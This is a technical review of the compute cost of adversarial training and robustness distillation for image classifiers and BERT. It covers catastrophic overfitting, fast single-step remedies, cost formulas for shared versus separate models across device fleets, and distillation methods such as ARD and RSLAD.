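Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the failure behind the 0.0% results. It destroys robustness almost at once, whereas robust overfitting reduces it over many epochs.

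*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the model had become more robust.

FGSM finds the most damaging change only if the loss is linear across the whole range of allowed changes, which is nearly true early in training. But the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust to every allowed change or by curving its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image no longer points towards damaging changes. In the second case, FGSM produces images that are easy to classify, so the training loss falls and nothing in the training process corrects the problem. PGD is less prone to this failure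 because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how straight the surface was with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the limit. The cosine is 1 when the gradients at the two points point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the ResNet-18 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the model lost its robustness.

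This failure does not require a large network, since it also occurred in one with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the failure to particular filters.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it adds variety, because a network that sees only changes of exactly 8 may learn to resist only those. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in PGD-10 training to the edge of the range, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10). They think a random start helps because, followed by clipping, it makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over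 a shorter distance. When they stopped training early, plain FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% and 45.6%). But de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, later avoided the failure with larger changes than plain FGSM makes, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

A random start only raises the perturbation limit at which training fails. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. A longer schedule can cause the failure at 8/255 as well. When Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with this method, robust accuracy under PGD-50 peaked at 41.3% and ended at 0.02%. Free training and PGD-2 also fail, but at larger limits.

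### Remedies and their cost

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training before the collapse. Running PGD-5 on one batch of training images after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse and adds very little compute. However, the model saved just before the collapse is often poor. For FGSM without a random start, Wong and colleagues got 38.9% robust accuracy this way, and only 71.1% clean accuracy. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from an early-stopped random-start run and 30.7% from PGD-10. Reducing the attack's step size also adds no compute, but the network then trains on weaker attacks than it will face.

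GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, and the collapse did not occur in 200-epoch training either. Because the penalty is computed from gradients, each weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM on a V100. Jia and colleagues timed a GradAlign run at 178 minutes and ordinary training at 26, a ratio of 6.8. Free training's developers measured about the same ratio for PGD-7, so GradAlign can cancel all the time saved by using a one-step attack. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that aligning the network's output scores instead of its gradients takes half the training time and gives better results, and that added noise prevents the collapse even without alignment.

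De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, also adds random noise to the image, up to twice the limit. It then takes one full attack step and doesn't clip the result to the limit. With a limit of 8, noise could move a colour value of 120 to 131, and the attack step could take it to 139, beyond the 128 that a test attack may reach. The larger noise and the lack of clipping are both changes from the earlier method, and both matter. When they kept the clipping, it removed part of the attack step and left a change closer to random noise, which lowered robustness. When they dropped the clipping but kept the noise small, the collapse returned at some limits.

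N-FGSM takes about as much compute as plain FGSM, and it matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). At 10/255 on CIFAR-10, where the random-start method had collapsed, its robust accuracy was 41.6%. On ImageNet at 6/255 it reached 17.1%, compared with 16.5% for the random-start method and 0.08% for plain FGSM. A WideResNet-28-10 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 needed twice the default amount of noise.

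PGD-10 remained more robust than N-FGSM, and the gap grew with the perturbation limit. A PGD-10 training step takes 4.6 times as much compute as an N-FGSM step, counting the weight update and assuming the attack passes skip weight gradients. De Jorge and colleagues give a ratio of ten for the attacks alone.

### Attacks on sampled subnetworks

All the methods so far run every attack pass through the whole network. Jia and colleagues make the passes themselves cheaper by leaving out part of the network. A ResNet consists of blocks with a shortcut around each, so a program can skip a block and send its input along the shortcut. For every batch, their method randomly chooses which blocks to keep, then runs a one-step attack from a random start on the subnetwork that remains. The chance of keeping block $\ell$ out of $L$ is

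$$p_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\,(1 - p_{\min})$$

with $p_{\min}$ starting at 0.5. In a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, the first starts with a 94% chance of staying and the last with 50%. Later layers depend on the features that earlier ones extract, so the method keeps the early blocks more often. The chances rise as training continues, and the final model is the whole network. Their description updates only the sampled subnetwork, while their pseudocode updates the whole network, which would save less.

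They compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs on one V100. The accuracies below are from each model's most robust epoch.

| Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26 | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Sampled subnetworks | 45 | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Single-step, random start | 51 | 73.8% | 37.1% |
| PGD-2 | 77 | 86.8% | 44.1% |
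| GradAlign | 178 | 84.0% | 43.5% |

The paper's introduction reports a 30% saving over single-step training, but these timings give 12%. The gain in robustness is more impressive, since the random skipping also prevented catastrophic overfitting. The lead over PGD-2 is less certain because it depends on a setting that controls how quickly the probability of keeping a block rises. At two of the six values that Jia and colleagues tried, AutoAttack accuracy was below that of PGD-2. Free training took 215 minutes in their tests only because they did not divide its epochs by $m$. Dividing by 8 would give about 27 minutes, close to ordinary training.

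PGD-2 is a good reference point for comparing training compute across many targets. At 8/255 it took three times as long as ordinary training, had the best clean accuracy of the robust models in the table, and came within about a point of the best robust accuracy. Large training runs such as ΔCLIP's have also used short attacks.

### Early pruning for language models

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of epochs that need an attack. They worked with BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that developers usually adapt to a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. Adversarial training of BERT adds small changes to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

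During adversarial training, their method also learns an importance score for each of BERT's attention heads and intermediate neurons, with a penalty that pushes the scores towards zero. The ranking of the heads and neurons settles after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The method then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values and finishes with ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks.

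The pruning method was 7 to 14 times faster than PGD training on five text datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full model was 7 to 10 times faster than PGD, so pruning contributed at most a 1.4-fold speedup. Nearly all the speedup came from running the attack for less than a third of an epoch.

Ordinary fine-tuning surprisingly leaves some robustness, even though ordinarily trained image classifiers have almost none. On film reviews from IMDB, the pruned model kept 63.8% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, compared with 30.2% for the PGD-trained model and 11.8% for the ordinary one. When Xi and colleagues chose the parts to remove without adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell to 6.4%, so the early adversarial phase seems to find parts that matter for robustness. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On news articles, the pruned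 model did better than PGD under TextFooler but worse under TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words. These attacks try a limited set of substitutions, so a more thorough search could lower all the figures. Robustness also dropped sharply when the researchers pruned too much, which limits the method's use for very small targets.

### Large language models

Adversarial training of large language models takes additional compute because text is made of separate tokens. An attack cannot move a small distance from one token to the next, as it can with a colour value, so a direct search has to try many substitutions and run the model on each. Changing the embeddings avoids this search. One forward and one backward pass give a direction for every number in every embedding, so each attack step takes one attack pass, as it does for images. However, a changed embedding usually matches no real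 token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type and may remain vulnerable to attacks made of real text. The benefit also seems to vary a great deal. In the BERT experiments of Xi and colleagues, PGD on embeddings raised accuracy under TextFooler from 11.8% to 30.2% on IMDB, but only from 17.9% to 18.1% on SST-2, a set of shorter film-review sentences. BERT is small and only classifies text in these tasks, so the results are a weak guide to models with billions of weights that write their own answers.

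## How does the cost grow when every target needs its own model?

Training every model separately takes compute in proportion to the number of models. A shared network takes more compute at the start and very little for each additional model, so it saves compute only above a certain number of models. Surveys of phone apps suggest that many developers ship fewer models than that.

### Two cost formulas

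Suppose a developer wants a robust model for each of $N$ targets and distils all of them from the same robust teacher. If the teacher takes $T$ GPU hours to train and each student takes $s$, the total is

$$C_{\text{separate}} = T + N s$$

The teacher's training counts only once because its weights stay fixed while the students learn from it. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) presents a method for taking many robust students from one network. It describes the cost of training a separate model for each target as growing linearly, and compares costs at 50 devices.

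In a shared scheme, the developer trains one large network and then picks a suitable smaller one from inside it for each target. If the one-off work takes $F$ GPU hours and each pick takes $e$, the total is

$$C_{\text{shared}} = F + N e$$

$F$ is usually larger than $T$ because the developer trains a large network first and then keeps training it until its smaller parts also work on their own.

Sharing takes less compute when $F + Ne < T + Ns$. Moving the fixed costs to one side and the costs per target to the other gives $F - T < N(s - e)$, and therefore

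$$N > \frac{F-T}{s-e}$$

as long as picking a network takes less compute than training one. The right-hand side is the break-even number. Its numerator is the extra compute at the start, and its denominator is the amount that each target pays back.

The saving is the ratio of the two totals. Dividing both by $N$ shows what happens in a large fleet:

$$\frac{T+Ns}{F+Ne} = \frac{T/N+s}{F/N+e} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{e}$$

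As $N$ grows, the fixed compute matters less, and the saving approaches $s/e$. If $e$ is zero, the saving eventually grows in proportion to $N$.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a teacher needs 60 GPU hours, each student needs 20, a shared network needs 140, and picking each smaller network from it takes half a GPU hour. Distillation and sharing use equal compute at 80/19.5, or about 4.1 targets, so sharing uses less compute from the fifth target on.

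| Targets | Separate | Shared | Saving | Saving if every target gets a new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 141 | 0.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 160 | 142.5 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 260 | 145 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 50 | 1,060 | 165 | 6.4 times | 24 times |
| 500 | 10,060 | 390 | 26 times | 103 times |

The method is the same in every row, so choosing a larger fleet is enough to raise the factor, up to the limit of 40 times. The last column counts 80 hours for each target, as if the developer retrained the teacher for every student. That assumption nearly quadruples the saving at 50 targets, although a developer would have little reason to retrain the teacher each time.

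The break-even number also depends on the developer's circumstances. Students differ in size, so $s$ is an average. If half the targets can use a student of half the width, at about 5 hours each, the average falls from 20 hours to 12.5, and sharing saves compute only with seven or more targets. If the developer already has a robust teacher that the shared network cannot start from, $T$ drops to zero and sharing saves compute with eight or more.

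Testing also reduces the saving. Every model, however the developer obtained it, needs a thorough attack test before release. A test that takes 1.5 GPU hours adds that amount to both $s$ and $e$, so the break-even number does not change. But the saving at 50 targets falls from a factor of 6.4 to 4.7, and the limit falls from 40 to about 11.

### Measured costs from ordinary training

Cai and colleagues published real figures for both formulas, although they trained on ImageNet without attacks. Their shared network took about 1,200 hours on V100 processors. They spent another 40 hours measuring the accuracy of 16,000 of the smaller networks inside it, which gave them the data to train a program that predicts the accuracy of the rest. They treat the search for each target's network as free. (It also requires a table of layer timings for each hardware platform, which they leave out of the GPU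 hours.)

Cai and colleagues compare their shared network with MobileNetV3-Large, a phone model that takes 180 GPU hours to train and reaches 75.2% accuracy. Weight sharing takes less compute than training that model separately for each target once there are at least seven targets. They also tried fine-tuning each extracted network for 25 or 75 epochs, which took about 25 or 75 GPU hours per network. This fine-tuning makes $e$ much larger.

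| Work on each extracted network | Accuracy | GPU hours for 40 targets | Saving at 40 targets | Limit of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 1,240 | 5.8 times | None |
| 25 epochs | 76.4% | 2,240 | 3.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 75 epochs | 76.9% | 4,240 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

The paper's claim that the cost stays constant as targets increase therefore holds only without fine-tuning. With 75 epochs of fine-tuning per target, weight sharing takes less compute than training separate models only from the twelfth target on, and it can never reduce compute by more than a factor of 2.4. The extra 0.9 points of accuracy may be worth it, but fine-tuning removes most of the saving.

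The savings depend even more on the baseline. Cai and colleagues also list MobileNetV2, an older phone model trained for 1,200 hours per target, and MnasNet, which spends 40,000 hours per target searching for a new design. At 40 targets, the same shared network without fine-tuning needs about 39 times fewer hours than MobileNetV2 and about 1,300 times fewer than MnasNet.

### How varied are the devices?

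$N$ is very large if each type of hardware counts as a target. In *Machine Learning at Facebook*, Wu, Brooks and colleagues used 2018 data to describe the phones and tablets that ran the company's apps. Facebook's neural network software was on more than a billion devices, covering over 10,000 device models and over 2,000 main chips. The most common chip was in fewer than 4% of devices. The top 50 chips covered 65% of the market, and the top 225 covered 95%.

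With the invented figures above, the saving would be 18 times with one model for each of those 225 chips, and 39 times with one for each of 10,000 device models. Facebook did not make a separate model for each target. Wu and colleagues found that general improvements that help on every chip, such as compressing the weights and storing numbers with fewer bits, were more effective. Tuning for particular processors made sense mainly where the company controlled the hardware, as with its Oculus headsets, or where there was little variety, as with iPhones.

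The chips also had more in common than their number suggests. Some differed only in their connectivity parts, and two old Arm processor core designs, the Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A7, accounted for over 63% of the main processors. Peak performance still varied by more than a factor of ten. That is a reason to offer a smaller model for slow phones, but a few model sizes could cover much of the range.

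### How many models do developers ship?

Many app developers seem to have shipped one model for all Android phones. In *Smart at what cost?*, Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) examined 16,653 of the most popular free apps on Google Play in April 2021 and extracted 1,666 models, most of them for images. They downloaded the apps once as a Samsung S10 and once as a phone three years older, and found no sign that the older phone received different models. The models ran 3.4 times slower on a cheap phone than on an expensive one, so developers had a reason to vary them.

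Only 318 of the 1,666 models were unique. The others were copies, often of free models that developers used unchanged. Among the unique models, 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers, which suggests that their developers had retrained only a small part of an existing network. For many apps, then, even $N = 1$ overstates the training.

The survey could have missed some variety. It left out encrypted models and those that apps download from outside Google Play. Both test phones were high-end when new, so it would not have found a special model version for cheap phones. An app that carries several model sizes and chooses between them on the phone would also have looked the same on both.

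Developers vary their models more between operating systems. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) compared 334 apps available on both iPhone and Android. The two versions used completely different models in 125 of these apps and all the same models in only 22. But different files do not always mean separate training. Of 332 matching pairs of models, 62 had the same structure and weights and differed only in file format.

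Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* makes it easy for developers to send different models to different phones according to memory, chip or device model. An example in its documentation sends one model to a particular phone, another to phones with at least 6 GB of memory, and none to the rest. The documentation does not show how many developers use this option.

Google's language models for phones come in a few sizes. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) presented two versions for Android in April 2026, the smaller of which runs three times as fast as the larger. Both run on accelerators from Google, MediaTek and Qualcomm. They are the basis for the next generation of Gemini Nano, Android's built-in model. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) says Gemini Nano has been available on over 140 million devices since its introduction. Neither post mentions adversarial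 training, so this example is relevant only to the number of sizes.

### Why distinct models belong in the formula

A developer uses more training compute when it needs a new set of weights. Copying the same weights to another million phones or converting a model to another file format requires no more training. Storing trained weights with fewer bits often requires none either, but it may change the model's robustness, so the model should be tested again. $N$ should therefore count the sets of weights that the developer would otherwise train separately.

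In the invented example, training two sizes separately takes 100 GPU hours, while training them with shared weights takes 141. A developer in Google's position would therefore do better to train each size separately if the sizes were the only consideration. The evidence comes almost entirely from phones, and makers of cameras or industrial equipment may need more models.

Developers may also ship so few models partly because each one costs so much to train and maintain. If models cost less, developers could ship more of them, and the extra models could be useful. Cai and colleagues compared a narrow version of MobileNetV2 with a network chosen for one type of graphics processor and fine-tuned for 25 epochs. At similar speed, the narrow MobileNetV2 reached 60.3% accuracy and the specialized network reached 72.6%, though part of that gain comes from a better design and longer training.

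If a developer would otherwise train only three model sizes, the right baseline is those three models, not 50 separate ones. In the invented example, training three sizes takes 120 GPU hours, while a shared network with 50 extracted models takes 165. Sharing gives the developer 47 more models for 45 more GPU hours, which may be worthwhile, but it increases the total compute.

### Retraining after new data or a new threat

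Developers usually update a model after release, for example because they have collected new images, added a class or learned of an attack that the original training did not cover. Retraining everything from scratch multiplies the totals for separate and shared training by the same number, so the saving factor and the break-even number stay the same, but the difference in hours grows. With 50 targets, a first release and three complete rebuilds take 4,240 GPU hours separately and 660 with sharing, a saving of 3,580 hours compared with 895 for the first release alone. With two targets, sharing takes more hours than separate training, and the excess grows from 41 hours to 164.

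Fine-tuning the existing weights takes less compute, but Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that simple fine-tuning on a new attack makes a model less robust to the attacks it already resisted. They add a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's output scores, which improved robust accuracy and added little training time in tests on three image datasets with over 100 combinations of attacks. With a shared network, one such update changes the weights of many students, so the developer would need to retest all of them against both the old attacks and the new one.

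Updates that need little compute can also shrink the saving from sharing. Suppose each update takes a tenth of the original training time, or 6 hours for the teacher, 2 for each student and 14 for the shared network. If the developer also has to pick the smaller network for each target again, each pick still takes half an hour. After ten updates, the total for 50 targets, including the original training, is 2,120 hours with separate students and 555 with sharing. Sharing then reduces the total by a factor of 3.8, down from 6.4 before the updates. If the earlier picks remain suitable, the shared total is only 305 hours and the factor rises to 7.0.

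Weight sharing helps most when a developer adds a new device and the data and threats have not changed. Training a separate model takes another 20 hours, unless an existing model is good enough, while a shared network needs only another half hour. But one of the networks already inside the shared network has to suit the new device. If the device needs a larger network or a different kind of design, the developer can train that model alone in 20 hours or build a new shared network in 140 hours.

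## What does distillation from a robust teacher save for each student?

Robustness distillation saves little compute per student. The methods that produce the most robust students still attack every student throughout its training, and they also run the teacher. Their main benefit is a more robust network of a given size. Methods that skip the attacks can be several times faster, but they usually lose some robustness and sometimes nearly all of it.

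### Three losses

Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the class probabilities that the teacher and the student output, $x$ a clean image, $x'$ its attacked version and $y$ the correct label. The teacher's weights stay fixed. Each method specifies which loss the attack maximizes and which loss the student is then trained to minimize.

| Method | The attack raises | The student reduces |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $L(f_S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(f_T(x)\,\Vert\,f_S(x'))$ |
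| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(f_T(x)\,\Vert\,f_S(x'))$ | the same, plus $\mathrm{KL}(f_T(x)\,\Vert\,f_S(x))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(f_T(x')\,\Vert\,f_S(x'))$ | the same |

Goldblum and colleagues' method, ARD, attacks the student in the usual way, using the correct label. It then trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. An optional loss term also trains the student to label clean images correctly.

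Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, start from the observation that TRADES is already a kind of distillation, in which the network's output on the clean image teaches its output on the attacked one. Their method, RSLAD, puts a robust teacher's output in that place and drops the correct labels altogether. The teacher's probabilities guide the attack and both parts of the student's loss. (ProARD's shared network also builds on RSLAD.)

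AdaAD, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, attacks by searching for the image on which the teacher and the student disagree most. Changing the image also changes the teacher's output, so every attack step has to compute a gradient through the teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) sets out AdaAD's losses beside those of the other two.

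### The cost of one training step

As before, a forward pass counts as one unit, an attack pass as two, and a forward pass followed by a full backward pass as three. Teacher and student units differ in size, so the table lists them separately. The last column adds them up for ten attack steps, with MobileNetV2 as the student and WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues report that one forward pass takes 187 million multiply-and-add operations for this student and 13.3 billion for this teacher, so one teacher unit equals about 71 student units.

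| Method | Student units | Teacher units | Total in student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 2k + 3 | 0 | 23 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 2k + 7 | 0 | 27 |
| Distillation on clean images | 3 | 1 | 74 |
| ARD | 2k + 3 | 1 | 94 |
| RSLAD | 2k + 6 | 1 | 97 |
| AdaAD | 2k + 3 | 2k + 1 | 1,520 |

ARD requires the same computation on the student as plain PGD training, and RSLAD requires slightly less than TRADES, but neither saves any attack passes. Because the student is so small, the single forward pass through the teacher takes three times as many operations as the rest of an ARD step. Even distillation on clean images, with no attack, takes more operations here than adversarial training without a teacher.

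A developer with many students can avoid most of this. In ARD and RSLAD, the teacher receives only clean images, so its outputs do not depend on the student. One forward pass can serve every student that trains on the same batch. The developer could also store the outputs for later students, provided they train on the same random crops and flips. For 50,000 images, 200 epochs and ten classes, the stored outputs come to 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes. If 50 students share the teacher's passes, an ARD step takes about 24 units per student.

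AdaAD does not allow this, because the teacher has to process images that an attack has fitted to a particular student. AdaAD's cost depends almost entirely on the teacher. Training the teacher with TRADES takes 27 teacher units per step, or about 1,920 student units. An AdaAD run of the same length for a phone-sized network therefore takes about four-fifths as much compute as training the teacher again.

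Lee and Chung (2025) differentiate the teacher once, at the clean image, and use the result to estimate how the teacher's score for the correct class changes during the attack. The attack steps then run only through the student. This reduces the teacher's work from 21 units to 3, and the total from about 1,520 student units to about 240. The estimate relies on the teacher's output changing almost linearly within the perturbation limit, which is more plausible for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one.

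Graphics processors tend to run large convolutions more efficiently than the small ones in MobileNetV2, so the teacher accounts for a smaller share of training time than of operations. But in the published times, the teacher adds nothing. On one RTX 2080 Ti, Goldblum and colleagues measured 41.09 hours for adversarial training of MobileNetV2 and 41.06 hours for ARD, both with PGD-10 and 200 epochs. Distillation on clean images took 5.13 hours, about what the student's own passes would need. Either the teacher's outputs were computed in advance or the reported times exclude the teacher. In both cases, the claim that ARD takes as long as adversarial training is supported only for developers who have found a way to share the teacher's work.

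### How much robustness distillation adds

On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues used adversarially robust distillation (ARD) to train a MobileNetV2 student from a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The student had 50.4% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.9% for the same architecture after PGD training and 44.8% after TRADES. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6%, less than one percentage point below the teacher's.

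Some students were more robust than their teachers. For example, a ResNet-18 student reached 51.2% robust accuracy after distillation from a ResNet-18 teacher with 44.5%. Since the two share an architecture, the student is unlikely to have gained this from the teacher alone. The teacher was also suspiciously weak, with lower clean and robust accuracy than a much smaller MobileNetV2 trained the same way. Goldblum and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and do not mention early stopping, so robust overfitting may have lowered the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained models. If so, part of ARD's advantage could come from softer targets reducing overfitting, which early stopping would also do.

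The comparison by Zi and colleagues is fairer in this respect. They saved each model at its best epoch and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their teacher, again a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, had 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.4% | 45.8% | 82.5% | 46.3% |
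| TRADES | 81.9% | 49.2% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| ARD | 83.9% | 49.2% | 83.2% | 48.3% |
| RSLAD | 83.4% | 51.5% | 83.4% | 50.2% |

ARD's lead over TRADES in robust accuracy shrinks to about a point on MobileNetV2 and disappears on ResNet-18, although its clean accuracy is two to three points higher. RSLAD gains two to three points of robust accuracy over TRADES, as well as some clean accuracy. However, RSLAD trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 in ARD's original schedule, so it used more compute.

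The RSLAD student comes within three points of its teacher's robust accuracy with about 5% of the weights and 1.4% of the operations per image. This saves compute every time a phone or camera classifies an image, but the training compute stays about the same or rises.

### A faster version and a slower one

Fast-ARD combines ARD with free adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times. Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 this way in about 5.1 hours, an eighth of the time ARD took. The teacher's outputs stay the same while a batch repeats, so the teacher needs to run only once per batch.

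With each batch repeated four times, Fast-ARD reached 37.1% robust accuracy under PGD-20. That is 14 points more than free training without a teacher, which reached 23.1%, but full ARD reached 50.4%. Repeating each batch eight times lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 76.4% and did not improve robustness. The single-step methods described earlier reached over 45% under stronger tests, though on a larger network, ResNet-18. The gap suggests that better fast attacks could improve distillation too.

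*CIARD* (2025) goes the other way and adds work. It uses two teachers, an ordinary one for clean images and a robust one for attacked images. The student's loss has three parts:

- a term that draws its answers on clean images towards those of the ordinary teacher;
- a term that draws its answers on attacked images towards those of the robust teacher;
- a "push" term that drives its answers away from the ordinary teacher's on attacked images which that teacher gets wrong.

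As the student improves, the attacks on it also begin to fool the robust teacher. So from epoch 50 of 300, the method also trains the robust teacher on the same attacked images. With a WideResNet-34-10 as the robust teacher and a single RTX 4090, this raises the time per epoch by 27%, from 111.06 to 140.56 seconds. If the first 50 epochs run at the faster rate, the whole run takes about 11.3 hours instead of 9.3.

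Adapting the robust teacher to the attacks on each student adds two hours per student, which matters more for a fleet than for one student. Fifty students would need about 100 extra hours, and they could not share the teacher's answers because each would have its own version of the teacher.

CIARD's benefit over RSLAD depends on how much a developer values clean accuracy. In *CIARD*'s own AutoAttack comparison on CIFAR-10, the CIARD ResNet-18 student had 88.9% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy, while the RSLAD student had 84.0% and 51.0%. On MobileNetV2, CIARD's robust accuracy was nearly four points below RSLAD's. CIARD has the higher average of clean and robust accuracy, but that average weights the two equally. A developer who chose distillation for robustness would prefer RSLAD, which also needs only one teacher.

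### Distillation on clean images

If a student could inherit robustness from its teacher using only clean images, the developer would need adversarial training only once, for the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher that had 44.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20. A MobileNetV2 student trained to match the teacher's outputs on only clean images reached 38.2%.

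Other teachers passed on much less robustness. The TRADES-trained WideResNet had 56.6% robust accuracy, but its student had only 21.7%. The student of a WideResNet trained with plain PGD had 5.5%, and only 1.3% on CIFAR-100. Matching the teacher on clean images determines the student's outputs at those points but doesn't limit how quickly they change nearby. Random crops and flips help because they give the student more points at which to match the teacher, but it can match the teacher at all of them and still be easy to fool in between.

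Even the better results may overstate the students' robustness. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 students and limited the overall size of the change to the input instead of the largest change to any one value. The students appeared fairly robust when the attack used a temperature of 1, but their robust accuracy fell sharply when it used 30, the temperature used in training.

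The reason is the vanishing gradient that also hindered PGD in the tests by Croce and Hein. A student trained at a temperature of 30 can learn scores such as 240 for cat and 120 for dog. Divided by 30, these become 8 and 4, which give probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of dog rounds to zero and the gradient vanishes. Dividing the scores by 30 restores the gradient without changing the student's decisions.

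Vaishnavi and colleagues report 20.9% robust accuracy for a student of a VGG11 teacher and 2.8% for a student of a ResNet-18 teacher, compared with 48.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. ARD also uses a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, so its results could be open to the same doubt. But in Zi and colleagues' tests, ARD's MobileNetV2 student kept 48.3% under AutoAttack, which includes attacks that rescaling does not affect, so most of its robustness seems to be real.

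### Matching the teacher's internal features

Vaishnavi and colleagues' own method, robust representation matching, copies a different part of the teacher. The layer before the last one produces a list of numbers that summarises the image, and the last layer turns this summary into class scores. A confident teacher's final probabilities say little more than the correct label, but its summary may say more about which features it relies on. The student minimises

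$$\lambda\,L(f_S(x),y) + D\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the two summaries and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The weight $\lambda$ has to be above zero, because the second term doesn't train the student's last layer, but a small value keeps the focus on the teacher's features. If the summaries differ in length, an extra layer converts one to the length of the other. All the images are clean, so a step costs three student units and one teacher unit.

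The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested it against perturbations of up to 8/255, using one of AutoAttack's four attacks with ten restarts. "Fast schedule" means mixed precision and a cyclic learning rate. The times exclude the teacher's training.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
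| PGD, original schedule | 150 | 723 | 1,808 | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| PGD, fast schedule | 40 | 289 | 193 | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Free training, fast schedule | 96 | 37 | 58 | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| Matching, VGG11 teacher | 48 | 38 | 30 | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Matching, ResNet-18 teacher | 48 | 40 | 32 | 80.3% | 48.7% |

In the paper's headline comparison, matching is about 58 times faster than training on the original schedule. A good part of that speedup comes from the faster schedule, as with the six-minute run discussed earlier. Matching with a ResNet-18 teacher is six times faster than PGD training on the fast schedule, but robust accuracy is 1.8 points lower and clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower.

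Distillation is also faster for a single student. Vaishnavi and colleagues report that, with the teacher's training included, it is 17.5 times faster than PGD training on the original schedule and 2.7 times faster than on the fast one. Those two figures cannot both be right, since the original schedule took 9.4 times as long as the fast one. Distillation is probably between 1.9 and 2.7 times faster than the fast schedule, which implies that the teacher took roughly an hour to train. Distilling fifty students would then take less than 30 hours, compared with 161 hours for training each one separately with PGD on the fast schedule.

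This is the largest saving per student in the distillation papers here that keeps most of the robustness, but the test may overstate that robustness. Croce and Hein showed that an attack on the cross-entropy loss alone can leave far too many images correctly classified, and these students were trained without attacks. Full AutoAttack results would be more convincing. The saving also may not carry over to a fleet of phones and cameras, which needs students smaller than the teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues used small teachers that needed little compute to train larger students. They did not test very small students, for which the teacher's forward pass can take more operations than attacking the student, as shown above.

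Robustness fell more on bigger images. For Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, the teacher was an adversarially trained AlexNet.

| Student | Method | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 254 | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Matching | 14 | 88.2% | 67.9% |
| VGG16 | PGD | 400 | 92.4% | 80.9% |
| VGG16 | Matching | 33 | 87.9% | 73.3% |

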